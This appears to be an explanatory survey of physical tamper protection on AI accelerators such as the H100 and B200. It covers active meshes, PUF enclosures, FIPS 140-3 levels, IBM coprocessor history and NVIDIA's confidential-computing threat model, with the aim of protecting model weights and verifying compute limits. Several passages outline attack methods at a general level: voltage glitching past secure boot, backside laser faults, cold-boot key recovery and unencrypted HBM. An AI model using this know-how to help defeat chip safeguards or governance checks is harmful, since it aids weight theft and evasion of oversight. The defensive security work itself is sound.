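# Physical Tamper Protection on AI Accelerator Chips and Its Cost in Reliability

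## What physical tampering with an AI chip means

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100 or B200, together with its memory and circuit board. Physical tampering means interfering with that hardware at close range, such as by opening a case, attaching a probe to a wire, swapping a component, or disturbing the power supply until the chip makes an error. Engineers have spent decades defending bank cards, SIM cards and the sealed modules that hold banks' cryptographic keys. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), tells that history largely through the attacks that worked. AI accelerators are a newer case. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much of the published research concerns small, low-power chips. An accelerator,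 by contrast, draws hundreds of watts and joins several pieces of silicon in one package. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list anti-tamper hardware among their field's open problems in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

### The parts within reach

The innermost part of an accelerator is the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and hold a model's weights, the learned numbers, while the model runs. A thin layer of dense wiring called the interposer connects the dies, and one package encloses them all. The package sits on a board with power circuitry and small memory chips for settings. The board sits in a tray that slides into a rack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 liquid-cooled Blackwell-generation accelerators.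 Each compute tray holds four accelerators, two ordinary processors (CPUs) and the network cards that link the rack to others. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer, monitors the hardware over its own network.

Outside the package, data travels between an accelerator and a CPU over PCIe, between accelerators over NVLink, and between racks over optical cables. An accelerator can encrypt this traffic, but it has to compute on unencrypted data. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) treat PCIe as open to eavesdropping and note that code and data must end up unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts both PCIe and NVLink on Blackwell, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A probe on those wires then yields only ciphertext,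 so an attacker who wants the weights has to go into the package. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI developers who expect state attackers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accordingly ask for tamper protection on the compute cores and memory as well as on the small circuit that stores the keys.

The connections between parts are a separate weakness, because an attacker may benefit from taking the assembly apart and rebuilding it differently, even if every die stays intact. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. One countermeasure is component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and stop working in an unfamiliar combination.

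### Secure boot, fused keys and attestation

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device, and secure boot keeps unauthorized versions off the chip. Each stage of the start-up code checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next stage before running it, and the chain begins in read-only code inside the chip. On the H100, the chain runs from the Foundation Security Processor to the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip, and then to a security processor called SEC2. Some boards add an external controller ahead of these. Many devices also have rollback protection, which uses a stored version number to block old firmware with known flaws. An attacker with physical access can undermine these protections. Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage can make an unprotected device accept unsigned firmware. They say designers commonly respond by having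 the chip repeat important checks.

The chip's identity depends on a secret key in its fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently. NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each H100 during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2 can read it. Because the key is permanent, the owner cannot replace it if someone copies it. Anderson describes laboratories reading fuses by stripping a chip layer by layer. This destroys the chip, so he considers the method of limited interest where every device has a different key. But an owner who wants to forge reports about how chips behave may accept losing one accelerator to obtain a working identity.

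Attestation uses such a key to convince a remote user that a device is trustworthy. *BOLT* (2025) describes the general pattern for accelerators: the user sends a random challenge, and the device returns a signature that only its private key can produce. Because each challenge is random, an old answer can't be reused. The H100 derives its signing key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Its report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with reference values. The fingerprints don't describe the physical state of the package, so a chip with a probe on its memory wiring could still return a valid report unless a sensor or seal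 supplies that information.

### What an attack requires

Specialists classify attacks by how far the attacker has to open the chip. The older classes were non-invasive and invasive. In 2001, Skorobogatov's *Semi-Invasive Attacks* added a class between them for attacks that remove the package but don't touch the passivation layer, the thin protective coat on the silicon.

| Class | What the attacker opens | Typical equipment | Time and traces |
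|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Nothing | Instruments that vary or measure power and clock signals | Often cheap to repeat once worked out; the owner may notice nothing |
| Semi-invasive | The package | Lasers, ultraviolet light, X-rays, electromagnetic fields | Reasonably short; the package shows damage |
| Invasive | The package and usually the passivation layer | Probing stations, focused ion beams | Hours or weeks in a specialized laboratory; destroys the package |

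The equipment has become easier to get, but skilled people are scarce. Anderson reports that a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild wiring at nanometer scale, rents for about $100 an hour. Laboratories sell old probing stations second-hand. When he wrote, reverse-engineering firms in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate, or some $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip of 100,000 gates.

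An accelerator is a far larger target, and designers can hide security circuits among its billions of transistors. Gu and colleagues argue that opening a modern package to probe its internal wiring or HBM is likely to ruin the silicon, and they give this as a reason for leaving such attacks out of scope. Their experiments concern data transfers, so their claim about probing is an informed judgment, not a measurement. The chip's size also makes defense harder, because there are more places to search for a circuit that someone planted during manufacture.

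### From a thief to the owner of the building

In 1991, IBM ranked attackers as clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations, a ranking that still appears in discussions of secure hardware. Anderson thinks it is dated because outsiders now rent the equipment that once distinguished funded organizations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it co-wrote with the research institute RAND, uses a scale from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations and counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights.

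The time an attacker can spend alone with the machine matters as much as money in physical tampering. A thief who steals a board has plenty of time but may lack skill, and may only want to resell it. A rogue employee or maintenance engineer has less time per visit but can come back. Anderson calls the engineer the difficult opponent, because he could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. An outside state has much greater means, and the draft SL5 standard assumes operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with budgets up to $1 billion. A state that owns the building is the hardest opponent of all, because it doesn't need to break in, can work on as many chips as it likes, and may have helped design or make the protection.

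Attackers also differ in how much they mind being discovered. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a division into three settings. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and strongly fear exposure. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In openly adversarial settings, they no longer care about being discovered. A company that evades domestic rules is a covert attacker. Petrie and Aarne compare this case to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging emissions tests, and expect that fear of whistleblowers would keep a tampering scheme small. A state that openly abandons a treaty is an open attacker and might put thousands of specialists to work.

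An attacker can steal a model's weights by compromising a single device, but may have to alter thousands or millions of chips to escape a limit on computing power. A defense that makes each attack slow and expensive is therefore much more useful for enforcing such a limit than for preventing the theft of weights.

### A server opened overnight

Four kinds of protection affect what happens when a technician slides a tray out of its rack, removes the lid, works inside for twenty minutes and puts everything back.

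Tamper resistance makes tampering slow, expensive or likely to destroy the chip. An ordinary lid offers almost no resistance. A block of hard resin around the board might turn a twenty-minute job into one that takes all night, although Anderson found that scraping such resin away mostly took patience. Resistance delays an attacker, so it achieves little if nobody inspects the chip.

Tamper evidence leaves signs that an inspector can find later, such as a broken seal showing that someone removed the lid. By the time of the inspection, the intruder may have stolen the secrets, and a skilled intruder may have replaced the seal. Tamper evidence works best against people who fear discovery and would have to open many machines.

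Tamper detection senses interference as it happens. The sensor might be a switch under the lid or an active mesh, which is a pattern of conductors that a circuit monitors for electrical changes caused by cuts and bridges. The sensor needs power even while the tray is out of the rack, and it must still work when the tampering happens. A technician on a second visit may have already disabled it during the first.

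Tamper response is the automatic action that follows the detection of tampering. It can be as mild as a log entry, which helps only if someone is monitoring the log. A stronger response is zeroization, which erases keys and other secrets so that the attacker can't steal them. The response can also permanently disable the chip.

The technician may have come to replace a failed part. A broken seal then has to be replaced and zeroized keys have to be reloaded, but if the tamper response disables the chip, a working accelerator is lost. Banks had this problem with the first security modules, in which the power for the key memory ran through switches on the lid. Maintenance crews erased the keys whenever they opened the lid to change the batteries, and the keys' custodians had to load them again. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, now grades tamper protection across its four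 security levels.

### Why anyone wants this on AI chips

The most immediate reason to tamper with an AI chip is to steal model weights. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a frontier model, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers, which would mean accepting limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

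Physical tampering can also expose customers' data. A hospital or bank that runs a model on rented accelerators sends its records to a building controlled by the operator. Confidential computing isolates the customer's work from the operator's staff and software, but the operator still has physical access to the hardware.

Under export controls and limits on use, the suspect is instead the chip's owner. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to some countries, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that smugglers have diverted them on a large scale. A chip that reported its location could help reveal smuggling. A chip that needed a current license to run, or that kept an accurate count of its computations, could let a regulator or a rival state check a promise about AI development. An owner who can copy the signing key or reset the counter can defeat all of these schemes,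 and he has years of physical access to the chip.

The most developed proposal of this kind is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, intend it to let companies and states make believable claims about their use of AI chips without revealing how their models work. A developer could show, for instance, that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. The design has two main parts:

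- The guarantee processor is a small, openly published processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It observes the work, checks it against a set of rules and signs the result. The parties can also configure it to block work that breaks the rules.
- The secure enclosure is a sealed boundary around the accelerator and the guarantee processor. When someone tampers with it, a detection system wipes the secret keys, and an optional further response makes the accelerator permanently inoperable.

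How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the promise is about the chip's past or future use. Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, since an inspector can find the damage and discount the chip's reports. A promise about future use requires a response that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules. flexHEG is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

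### What a response protects and what it gives up

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an attacker who copies model weights with a probe breaks it. Integrity means that hardware, software and data stay as they should be, and an attacker who resets a computation counter breaks it. Availability is the share of time in which the hardware can do its work, and anyone who can unplug the hardware can reduce it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft lists all three as objectives. NVIDIA's confidential computing covers confidentiality and integrity but does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the host machine can stop the work.

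Tamper response sacrifices availability to protect confidentiality and integrity. Erasing the keys keeps them from an intruder but also halts whatever the accelerator was doing, even if there was no intruder. A more sensitive sensor misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, which Anderson describes as a trade-off between security and robustness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate that hardly matters on one chip can disrupt training on a cluster of thousands. A harsher response makes each false alarm more damaging, and an attacker who learns to trigger the alarm can cause that damage deliberately.

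## Coatings, shields and sensing meshes

Many of the barriers around a chip can't raise a false alarm, because they don't sense anything. Glass, resin and metal simply get in an attacker's way. An active mesh can detect an attack that those materials would only slow down, but it needs a circuit to read it and a source of power. From the silicon outwards, the main barriers are:

| Barrier | What it blocks or reveals | What it misses | Power needed |
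|---|---|---|---|
| Passivation | Moisture, scratches and direct contact with the wiring | Light and electromagnetic fields; laboratory tools | None |
| Metal shield layers | Light and probes from the front | Ion beams; anything from the back | None |
| Active mesh on the die | Cuts and bridges in the top wiring | Anything from the back; careful rewiring while the chip is off | Yes |
| The bare silicon of the die's back | Direct contact and visible light | Infrared light | None |
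| Opaque coating | A direct view of the circuits; shows scratches | X-rays | None |
| Epoxy potting | Quick access to the board; shows cutting and drilling | Slow removal by an unsupervised attacker | None |
| Metal cover | Hands, tools and some electromagnetic signals | Cutting through the metal | Only for switches under the lid |
| Enclosure wall with a mesh | Drilling and cutting from any side | Holes finer than the mesh; some skilled repairs | Yes, unless the wall itself supplies the key |

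### On the silicon

Manufacturers put a passivation layer on chips to protect them from the environment, not from attackers. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson recalls that the only other physical protection early smartcards had was ordinary epoxy and the microscopic size of their circuits. Attackers can open the passivation with standard chip-testing equipment. Some manufacturers add a harder coating of silicon carbide or boron nitride, which forces an attacker using a focused ion beam to work slowly, because working too fast builds up an electrical charge that can ruin the chip.

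The metal wiring above the transistors also obstructs attacks. By 2007, smartcard chips typically had seven metal layers, and optical attacks from the front had become difficult, mostly because the metal blocked the light. A designer can add a plain metal shield on top, but it gives no signal when an ion beam cuts through it.

In 1995 the chipmaker STM turned the top metal layer into a sensor. A single line zigzagged between grounded lines, so cutting it broke the circuit and bridging it to a neighboring line shorted it to ground. The chip checked the line as soon as it had power and overwrote its keys if it found a fault. Other manufacturers used several lines and sent the chip's real signals along them, so an attacker had to repair any line he cut. Microchip's product documentation page *Anti-tamper Mesh* describes a current version. The mesh covers the entire system controller and cryptographic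 processor, and a cut or short raises an alarm.

This kind of mesh is much weaker when the chip is off. Anderson says an unpowered shield is straightforward to defeat with a focused ion beam, because the attacker can reroute the wiring before anything checks it.

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the die without disturbing the passivation, shield or mesh. Attackers use lasers this way mainly to cause errors, and sometimes to read memory. Researchers have caused single errors with this method in chips with features as small as 28 nanometers. An accelerator's features are smaller, so a laser spot about a micrometer wide would cover many transistors and be hard to aim. But manufacturers usually mount high-power processors face down, which leaves the back of the die facing the cooler, and a protective layer there would have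 to let all the heat through.

### Around the board

An opaque coating hides the components only in visible light. When Immler, Obermaier and colleagues X-rayed a protective cover in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), they could see the mesh through a solid copper layer.

Epoxy potting encloses the components in a solid block. By about 2000, the better security modules had the processor, key memory and alarm circuits inside the block, and batteries and other replaceable parts outside it. The designers expected a guard to accompany the maintenance engineer and notice any cutting or drilling. Anderson doubts that a guard on minimum wage could tell a specialist's repair from an attack.

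Early modules had lid switches that detected opening but not cutting, so attackers cut through the metal casings. Manufacturers responded with light sensors and tilt switches. HP's Atalla module, which Immler and colleagues examined, has two covers clamped tightly to the circuit board. Prying them apart relieves the pressure and opens several electrical connections. The covers also contain a coarse mesh, and ten batteries keep the monitoring circuit running.

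A wall with a finer mesh detects the hole itself. The company Gore made an envelope for IBM's modules from a flexible polymer printed with conductive tracks. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 micrometers apart. The envelope has four layers of tracks with no visible gaps, and it wraps around the board so that an attacker has to go through them from any direction. The track layout also differs between devices, so an attacker who dissects one module can't rely on the next having the same layout. HP's mesh is a single loop with tracks 1 millimeter wide, which leaves no room for this variation.

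### How a circuit reads a mesh

A circuit measures a mesh in four steps:

1. The circuit applies an electrical signal to a track.
2. It measures either the track's resistance or the capacitance between that track and another one. Capacitance is the amount of charge that two separated conductors hold for a given voltage.
3. It compares the result with a reference value from the intact mesh.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

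In a resistive mesh, a cut stops the current, so the measured resistance becomes extremely high. A bridge lowers the resistance by giving the current a shorter path. In a capacitive mesh, a cut disconnects part of a conductor and usually reduces the capacitance, while a bridge joins conductors that should be separate. Nearby metal can also change the reading.

Resistive meshes are simpler than capacitive ones, but they detect changes only in their own tracks, and Immler and colleagues warn that an attacker could replace a track with a matching resistor. A capacitive mesh is harder to imitate because the important differences in capacitance are a few femtofarads, or millionths of a billionth of a farad.

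Their own cover, 140 millimeters on each side, uses ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. Sixteen transmitting electrodes cross sixteen receiving electrodes to form 256 measuring points, each combining about 1,800 crossings. The tracks and the gaps between them are 100 micrometers wide, so a hole 300 micrometers across spans a track, a gap and another track. Wherever it lands, it cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. A 300-micrometer drill bit reaches about 4.5 millimeters at best, but the cover's outer surface is 7.4 millimeters above the board. An attacker drilling to the board therefore needs a wider bit, which makes a hole the mesh is sure to detect.

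The circuit has to find very small variations within a much larger signal. A measuring point has a total capacitance of roughly 40 to 50 picofarads, but the random variation between neighbors is about a thousand times smaller. The circuit therefore measures neighboring points in pairs. If both have the same nominal capacitance N, with random variations a and b, then:

(N + a) − (N + b) = a − b

The large common part cancels, and so do many temperature effects. This turns 256 points into 128 differences. The circuit also measures each point's total capacitance separately and treats a shift of more than 15% of the average as tampering. Measuring all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds. Averaging ten readings reduces the noise from 1.7 to about 0.5 femtofarads but takes 384 milliseconds.

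A battery limits how well a sealed device can monitor for tampering while its main power is off. Obermaier and Immler argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) that battery-backed monitoring can respond instantly, but that its tiny power budget makes sensitive measurement difficult. Immler and colleagues measured an average draw of 0.6 watts for their circuit in full operation, which would soon drain a small battery. A battery also has to last through storage and shipping, and the keys disappear when it runs out.

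### Walls that supply the key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) enclosure can work without the battery because its secret comes from the wall. No two meshes have exactly the same track widths and surface roughness, so each has a slightly different pattern of capacitances.

At the factory, the circuit measures this pattern and derives a key from it. The key encrypts the device's secrets, and the circuit then discards the key, keeping only some correction data. At each start-up, it measures the wall again, uses the correction data to remove small errors, and recovers the same key. If someone has damaged the wall, there are too many errors to correct and the secrets stay encrypted. The device's memory holds no key while the device is off, so an attacker who steals it in that state can't read the key from memory. While the device is running, the same sensors monitor the wall continuously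 and can trigger zeroization.

To test how much of the key a hole would destroy, Immler and colleagues drilled through several covers. They had to switch off the basic check for broken tracks, which alone would have detected every severed electrode. A 0.3-millimeter hole changed at least 23 of the 128 differences. By their estimate, each difference contributes at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so the hole destroyed about 80 bits of the key. To recover those bits, an attacker might have to search up to 2⁸⁰ possibilities. One hole near the start of an electrode changed all but one of the 128 values.

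Repairing the tracks made the attacks more promising. With the tracks reconnected after a 5-millimeter hole, 18 values were still wrong. An attacker would have to guess about 62 bits, which the researchers no longer considered infeasible. They had made this attack easier by exposing the target chip and repairing the inner tracks before they fitted the cover. After a repaired 0.3-millimeter hole, only 8 values were wrong, or about 28 bits by the same arithmetic. The total-capacitance measurement still revealed both attacks, so it matters as much as the PUF, and the researchers claim only security comparable to the second-highest grade of the US standard.

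*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) addresses the problem of how much error the correction data should allow the device to correct. Temperature and other surrounding conditions change the measurements even when nobody touches the wall, so a device that corrects too little can lock out its owner on an ordinary warm day. Too much correction also removes the changes caused by a small hole, and the attacker gets the key.

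Petrie and Aarne add three limits that matter for AI chips:

- **Speed:** Generating the key might take seconds, whereas stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds. The measured times for Immler's cover are shorter, but they cover only the sensing, and a reading of 384 milliseconds is still slow by this standard. A PUF therefore needs active sensing alongside it while the device is running.
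- **Exposure in use:** The key has to pass through wires and registers when the device uses it, and an attacker who reaches them could read it with a probe or a laser. A PUF that can produce many different keys doesn't solve this, because decrypting the same stored data requires the same key each time. The designers can instead arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.
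- **Replaceable secrets:** A lost key disables an accelerator only if the encrypted data is essential and unavailable elsewhere. If the data is firmware common to many chips, a single leak from the manufacturer could revive all of them.

The third limit affects promises about how a chip will be used much more than it affects confidentiality, because destroying the key still protects a customer's private data even if the thief later gets the chip to run.

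### What the four levels require

Few buyers can test an enclosure by drilling into it, so many rely on certification. The US standard has had four security levels since 1994. According to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, the standard's developers wanted it to cover data ranging from low-value administrative records to data that protects lives, and locations ranging from guarded buildings to completely unprotected places.

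AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a guide for users of one of its programmable processors, and a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) describe the physical requirements. Each level adds to the one before:

- **Level 1** requires production-grade components with standard passivation.
- **Level 2** requires tamper evidence and a covering that prevents a direct view of the internal workings.
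- **Level 3** requires a strong enclosure or coating, resistance to probing through openings, and detection at removable covers and doors. Opening one must immediately erase all unprotected secrets. Any tamper-evident seals must be numbered or otherwise identifiable. The module must also either respond to abnormal temperature and voltage or pass tests showing that they don't compromise it.
- **Level 4** requires detection and response across the entire enclosure. Passing temperature and voltage tests is no longer enough, so the module needs built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and it must also resist deliberately induced errors.

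ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has since replaced the 2012 edition of the international standard behind these requirements. The new edition rewrote many requirements but kept the four levels.

The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, because a level 3 module can have sensors at its door but none in its walls. Anderson says experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack under the earlier versions of the standard. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and the sixth. Many of the better commercial products fell between levels 3 and 4, which the industry called "level 3.5". *SpaceTEE* (2017) counted only 13 of the 332 modules on the official list as meeting the level 4 physical requirements.

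A module certified at a higher level doesn't necessarily have a finer mesh. HP certified its Atalla module at both level 3 and level 4, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could see was that the level 4 version erased its secrets outside a certain temperature range. NIST warns that conformance alone does not ensure that a module is secure.

### What attackers broke in IBM's coprocessors

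IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are the best-documented of the security modules that banks use. Anderson describes how IBM improved the coprocessors' enclosures as weaknesses were discovered.

In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS system had loops of thin nichrome wire embedded in epoxy. The designers expected that anyone cutting through the epoxy would break the wire, which would erase the keys. But an attacker could slowly wear away the resin, expose the wire intact and bypass it. As late as 2018, Skorobogatov got through wires embedded in epoxy to reach a live, battery-powered chip in the Digipass 270, a commercial authentication device.

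The IBM 4753, launched in 1991, combined a metal shield with a membrane printed in conductive ink. Its successor, the 4758, had four overlapping zigzag patterns of conductors inside a urethane sheet. IBM potted the sheet in a chemically similar material, which made the conductors hard for an attacker to find. Solid aluminum shielding and a filter on the power supply kept signals that could reveal information from escaping. IBM placed the shielding inside the membrane, so an attacker could not cut a slot in the metal to use as an antenna without first breaking the membrane. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4.

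Anderson and his students put a great deal of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware. They did break the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that caused the module to reveal PINs or keys. This involved no physical tampering, so it did not trigger the mesh. The commands were largely inherited from older equipment that the 4758 had to remain compatible with, and most competing modules were worse.

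Petrie and Aarne say in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. If they mean the 4758, only its software was broken, according to Anderson. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the level 4 devices that IBM and a company called Private Machines were selling in 2025, but neither company has published much about its protections. A skilled university group failed to get through the 4758's walls, which is good evidence that the walls would stop a well-equipped criminal, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a state with a large laboratory and hundreds of units to practice on.

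### Why an accelerator is hard to wrap

IBM rates a later model, the 4765, for operation only between 10 and 35 °C. This narrow range suggests that heat could be a problem for the same kind of envelope around an AI accelerator. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, as Petrie and Aarne note, and a cooler has to remove that heat continuously.

Resin is a poor conductor of heat. The temperature difference across a layer is:

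ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

Here P is the heat flowing through the layer, t its thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Suppose 1,200 watts had to pass through one millimeter of ordinary epoxy (conductivity about 0.2 watts per meter per degree) over 16 square centimeters of silicon. The formula gives a temperature difference of 3,750 °C, so the chip would fail long before the difference got that large. A special resin with ten times the conductivity, in a layer a tenth as thick, would reduce the difference to about 38 °C. That might be tolerable in some designs, but it would use up much of the cooling margin. The thinner layer would also be far less resistant to cutting.

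Petrie and Aarne say the boundary could either lie between the chip and its cooler or enclose both. In the first case it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, and in the second the heat has to pass through it. Immler's prototype has room for a heat sink beneath its cover, but the circuits it protects produce far less heat than an accelerator.

Heat also makes the mesh harder to read. Immler and colleagues tested their design from −20 to 60 °C. A mesh next to an accelerator could heat and cool quickly as jobs start and stop. Widening the tolerances to allow for these changes would make small holes harder to detect. Electrical noise from the accelerator is another likely problem, although grounded layers on both sides of Immler's mesh block some interference.

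Existing protections may still be adaptable, but there is little direct evidence. O'Gara and colleagues say that testing them on high-performance AI chips may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation, and suggest using programmable chips for early experiments instead. At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build a product. In a recruiting post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware that prevent nanometer-scale modifications, but gives no test results.

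### When one attack defeats several layers

No single barrier is sufficient, so designers combine them. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three barriers. If the barriers fail independently, he gets past all three once in a thousand attempts. But if a single technique defeats all three one time in twenty, the third barrier adds almost nothing against an attacker who knows the technique.

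Passivation, a hard coating, a metal shield and an active mesh on the front of a die share a weakness, because a laser aimed at the back avoids all four. Similarly, a lid switch, a light sensor and a wall mesh that share a battery all stop working when it runs out.

Cold can defeat every layer that erases keys by cutting the power. Ordinary static memory keeps its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker who gets inside during that time can recover the keys even though every sensor worked. Memory can also retain a faint imprint of data held for years. Anderson describes one security module in which about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old key values at power-up, which was enough to reconstruct the keys. Better modules have temperature alarms, but an extra mesh would not have helped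 with either problem.

Layers are most useful when they detect different physical effects. In one of the drilling tests by Immler and colleagues, a hole cut both electrodes of a pair equally, which canceled much of the change in the difference between them, but the total-capacitance reading still showed the hole. However, the two measurements share an analog circuit and a microcontroller, so an attacker who took over the microcontroller could disable both. The design partly guards against this by sending two independent signals to the protected computer. One of them varies unpredictably, so cutting or freezing the connection also counts as an alarm.

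O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending this idea to a whole system, with protections that check one another and can trigger one another's responses. An attacker then can't study and defeat them one at a time. But one faulty sensor could trigger the response of every layer connected to it.

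## What NVIDIA and AMD say their chips resist

NVIDIA's published documents give little evidence that the company protects its AI accelerators with shielding and coatings. Its main public accounts of accelerator security are two white papers on confidential computing. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) covers the H100, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) extends the account to the next generation. Both papers describe keys, signed firmware, encryption and rules about which parts of the system may read which memory, but their discussions of threats and countermeasures mention no coating, shield layer, mesh or tamper sensor.

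The closest thing to support comes from outside the company. Gu and colleagues write that modern GPUs have "protective layers" in their packages, and give this as one reason why opening a package is likely to ruin the chip. They don't identify the layers or attribute them to NVIDIA. All modern packages contain materials that protect the silicon from moisture and mechanical stress, so the phrase may refer only to these.

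NVIDIA may also have protections that it keeps secret, since a description of a sensor would help an attacker avoid it. The public evidence looks like this:

| Protection on NVIDIA accelerators | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fused identity key, on-die root of trust, signed firmware | Documented | Both white papers |
| Encrypted PCIe traffic; encrypted NVLink traffic on Blackwell | Documented | Both white papers for PCIe, the 2025 paper for NVLink |
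| Debug port disabled in confidential mode | Documented | Both white papers |
| Opaque covering that shows damage | Inferred | The H100's Level 2 certificate |
| Package layers that make opening the chip risky | Inferred | Gu and colleagues |
| Coating, shield or mesh designed to stop an attacker | Undisclosed | None |
| Sensors that detect tampering | Undisclosed | None |

### Where NVIDIA draws the line

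NVIDIA set three goals for the H100's confidential mode. The first two are to stop the host machine from reading or altering a customer's code and data. The third is to protect against "basic physical attacks". Nertney gives one example, the interposer, which sits on a connection between two components and records what passes through. Engineers routinely use interposers to debug new hardware, so an attacker can buy one. NVIDIA says it aims to prevent interposers on PCIe, or on the DDR memory attached to the CPU, from leaking data or code.

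The threats that NVIDIA counts as in scope are:

- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- reinstalling old software with known flaws
- attacks on the cryptography
- restoring old data or replaying recorded messages

The lists put "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope, but they don't define "sophisticated". Disturbing the supply voltage, for example, doesn't require opening anything and may need only modest equipment, but it is very different from recording traffic on a bus. A buyer can't tell from the lists whether NVIDIA designed the H100 to withstand a voltage attack.

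*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study, describes the threat model more concretely. In its description, an attacker can change the GPU's settings, load different firmware, move the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another, pull it out of its slot, or record traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The model excludes opening the package to probe the HBM wiring, because NVIDIA's design treats such attacks as highly impractical.

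Because of this exclusion, the H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM. A CPU in confidential mode does encrypt its memory, because the memory modules sit in sockets that anyone who opens the server can reach. The H100 instead sets aside a protected region, which can be about 90% of the memory, and blocks direct access to it from outside. Data enters and leaves through a shared staging area, and the sender encrypts it first. These rules stop a malicious host from reading the protected memory, but not a probe that touches the wires.

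The H100's HBM transfers roughly 3 terabytes per second. An encryption circuit that handled 16 bytes per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz would process 24 gigabytes per second, so the chip would need about 125 of them to encrypt the HBM at full speed. The circuits would also increase power consumption and add some delay to memory accesses. NVIDIA leaves the HBM unencrypted, which keeps the memory at full speed in confidential mode, but the only documented obstacle to probing the memory wiring is then the difficulty of opening an ordinary package.

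Excluding denial of service is reasonable for a cloud customer. Nertney points out that the session keys disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets, so an attacker who cuts the power wastes the customer's time but doesn't learn any secrets. But the exclusion means that NVIDIA's threat model doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately triggers a protective shutdown.

### The protections NVIDIA documents

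The fused identity key is the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys every other copy of the private half during manufacture. An attacker who later broke into NVIDIA's records would therefore find no private keys. The customer still has to trust that the factory destroyed the copies.

NVIDIA strengthened its firmware protection over several generations. The V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, and the T4 also encrypted the firmware to make it harder for attackers to study the code for flaws. The Ampere generation added an external controller that could reject firmware NVIDIA had revoked. On the H100, a root of trust inside the die checks the identity key and the firmware. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset.

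Little public information is available about the circuits that do this work. The description of the H100's SEC2 security processor as the only one that can read the identity key comes from NVIDIA's patents. Gu and colleagues note that the patents also assign attestation to SEC2, whereas an NVIDIA conference talk assigns it to the Foundation Security Processor. They consider the difference harmless for ordinary users because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It would matter more to someone assessing physical security, who needs to know which circuit handles the key and what surrounds it. Because the firmware is closed, they had to infer much of the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

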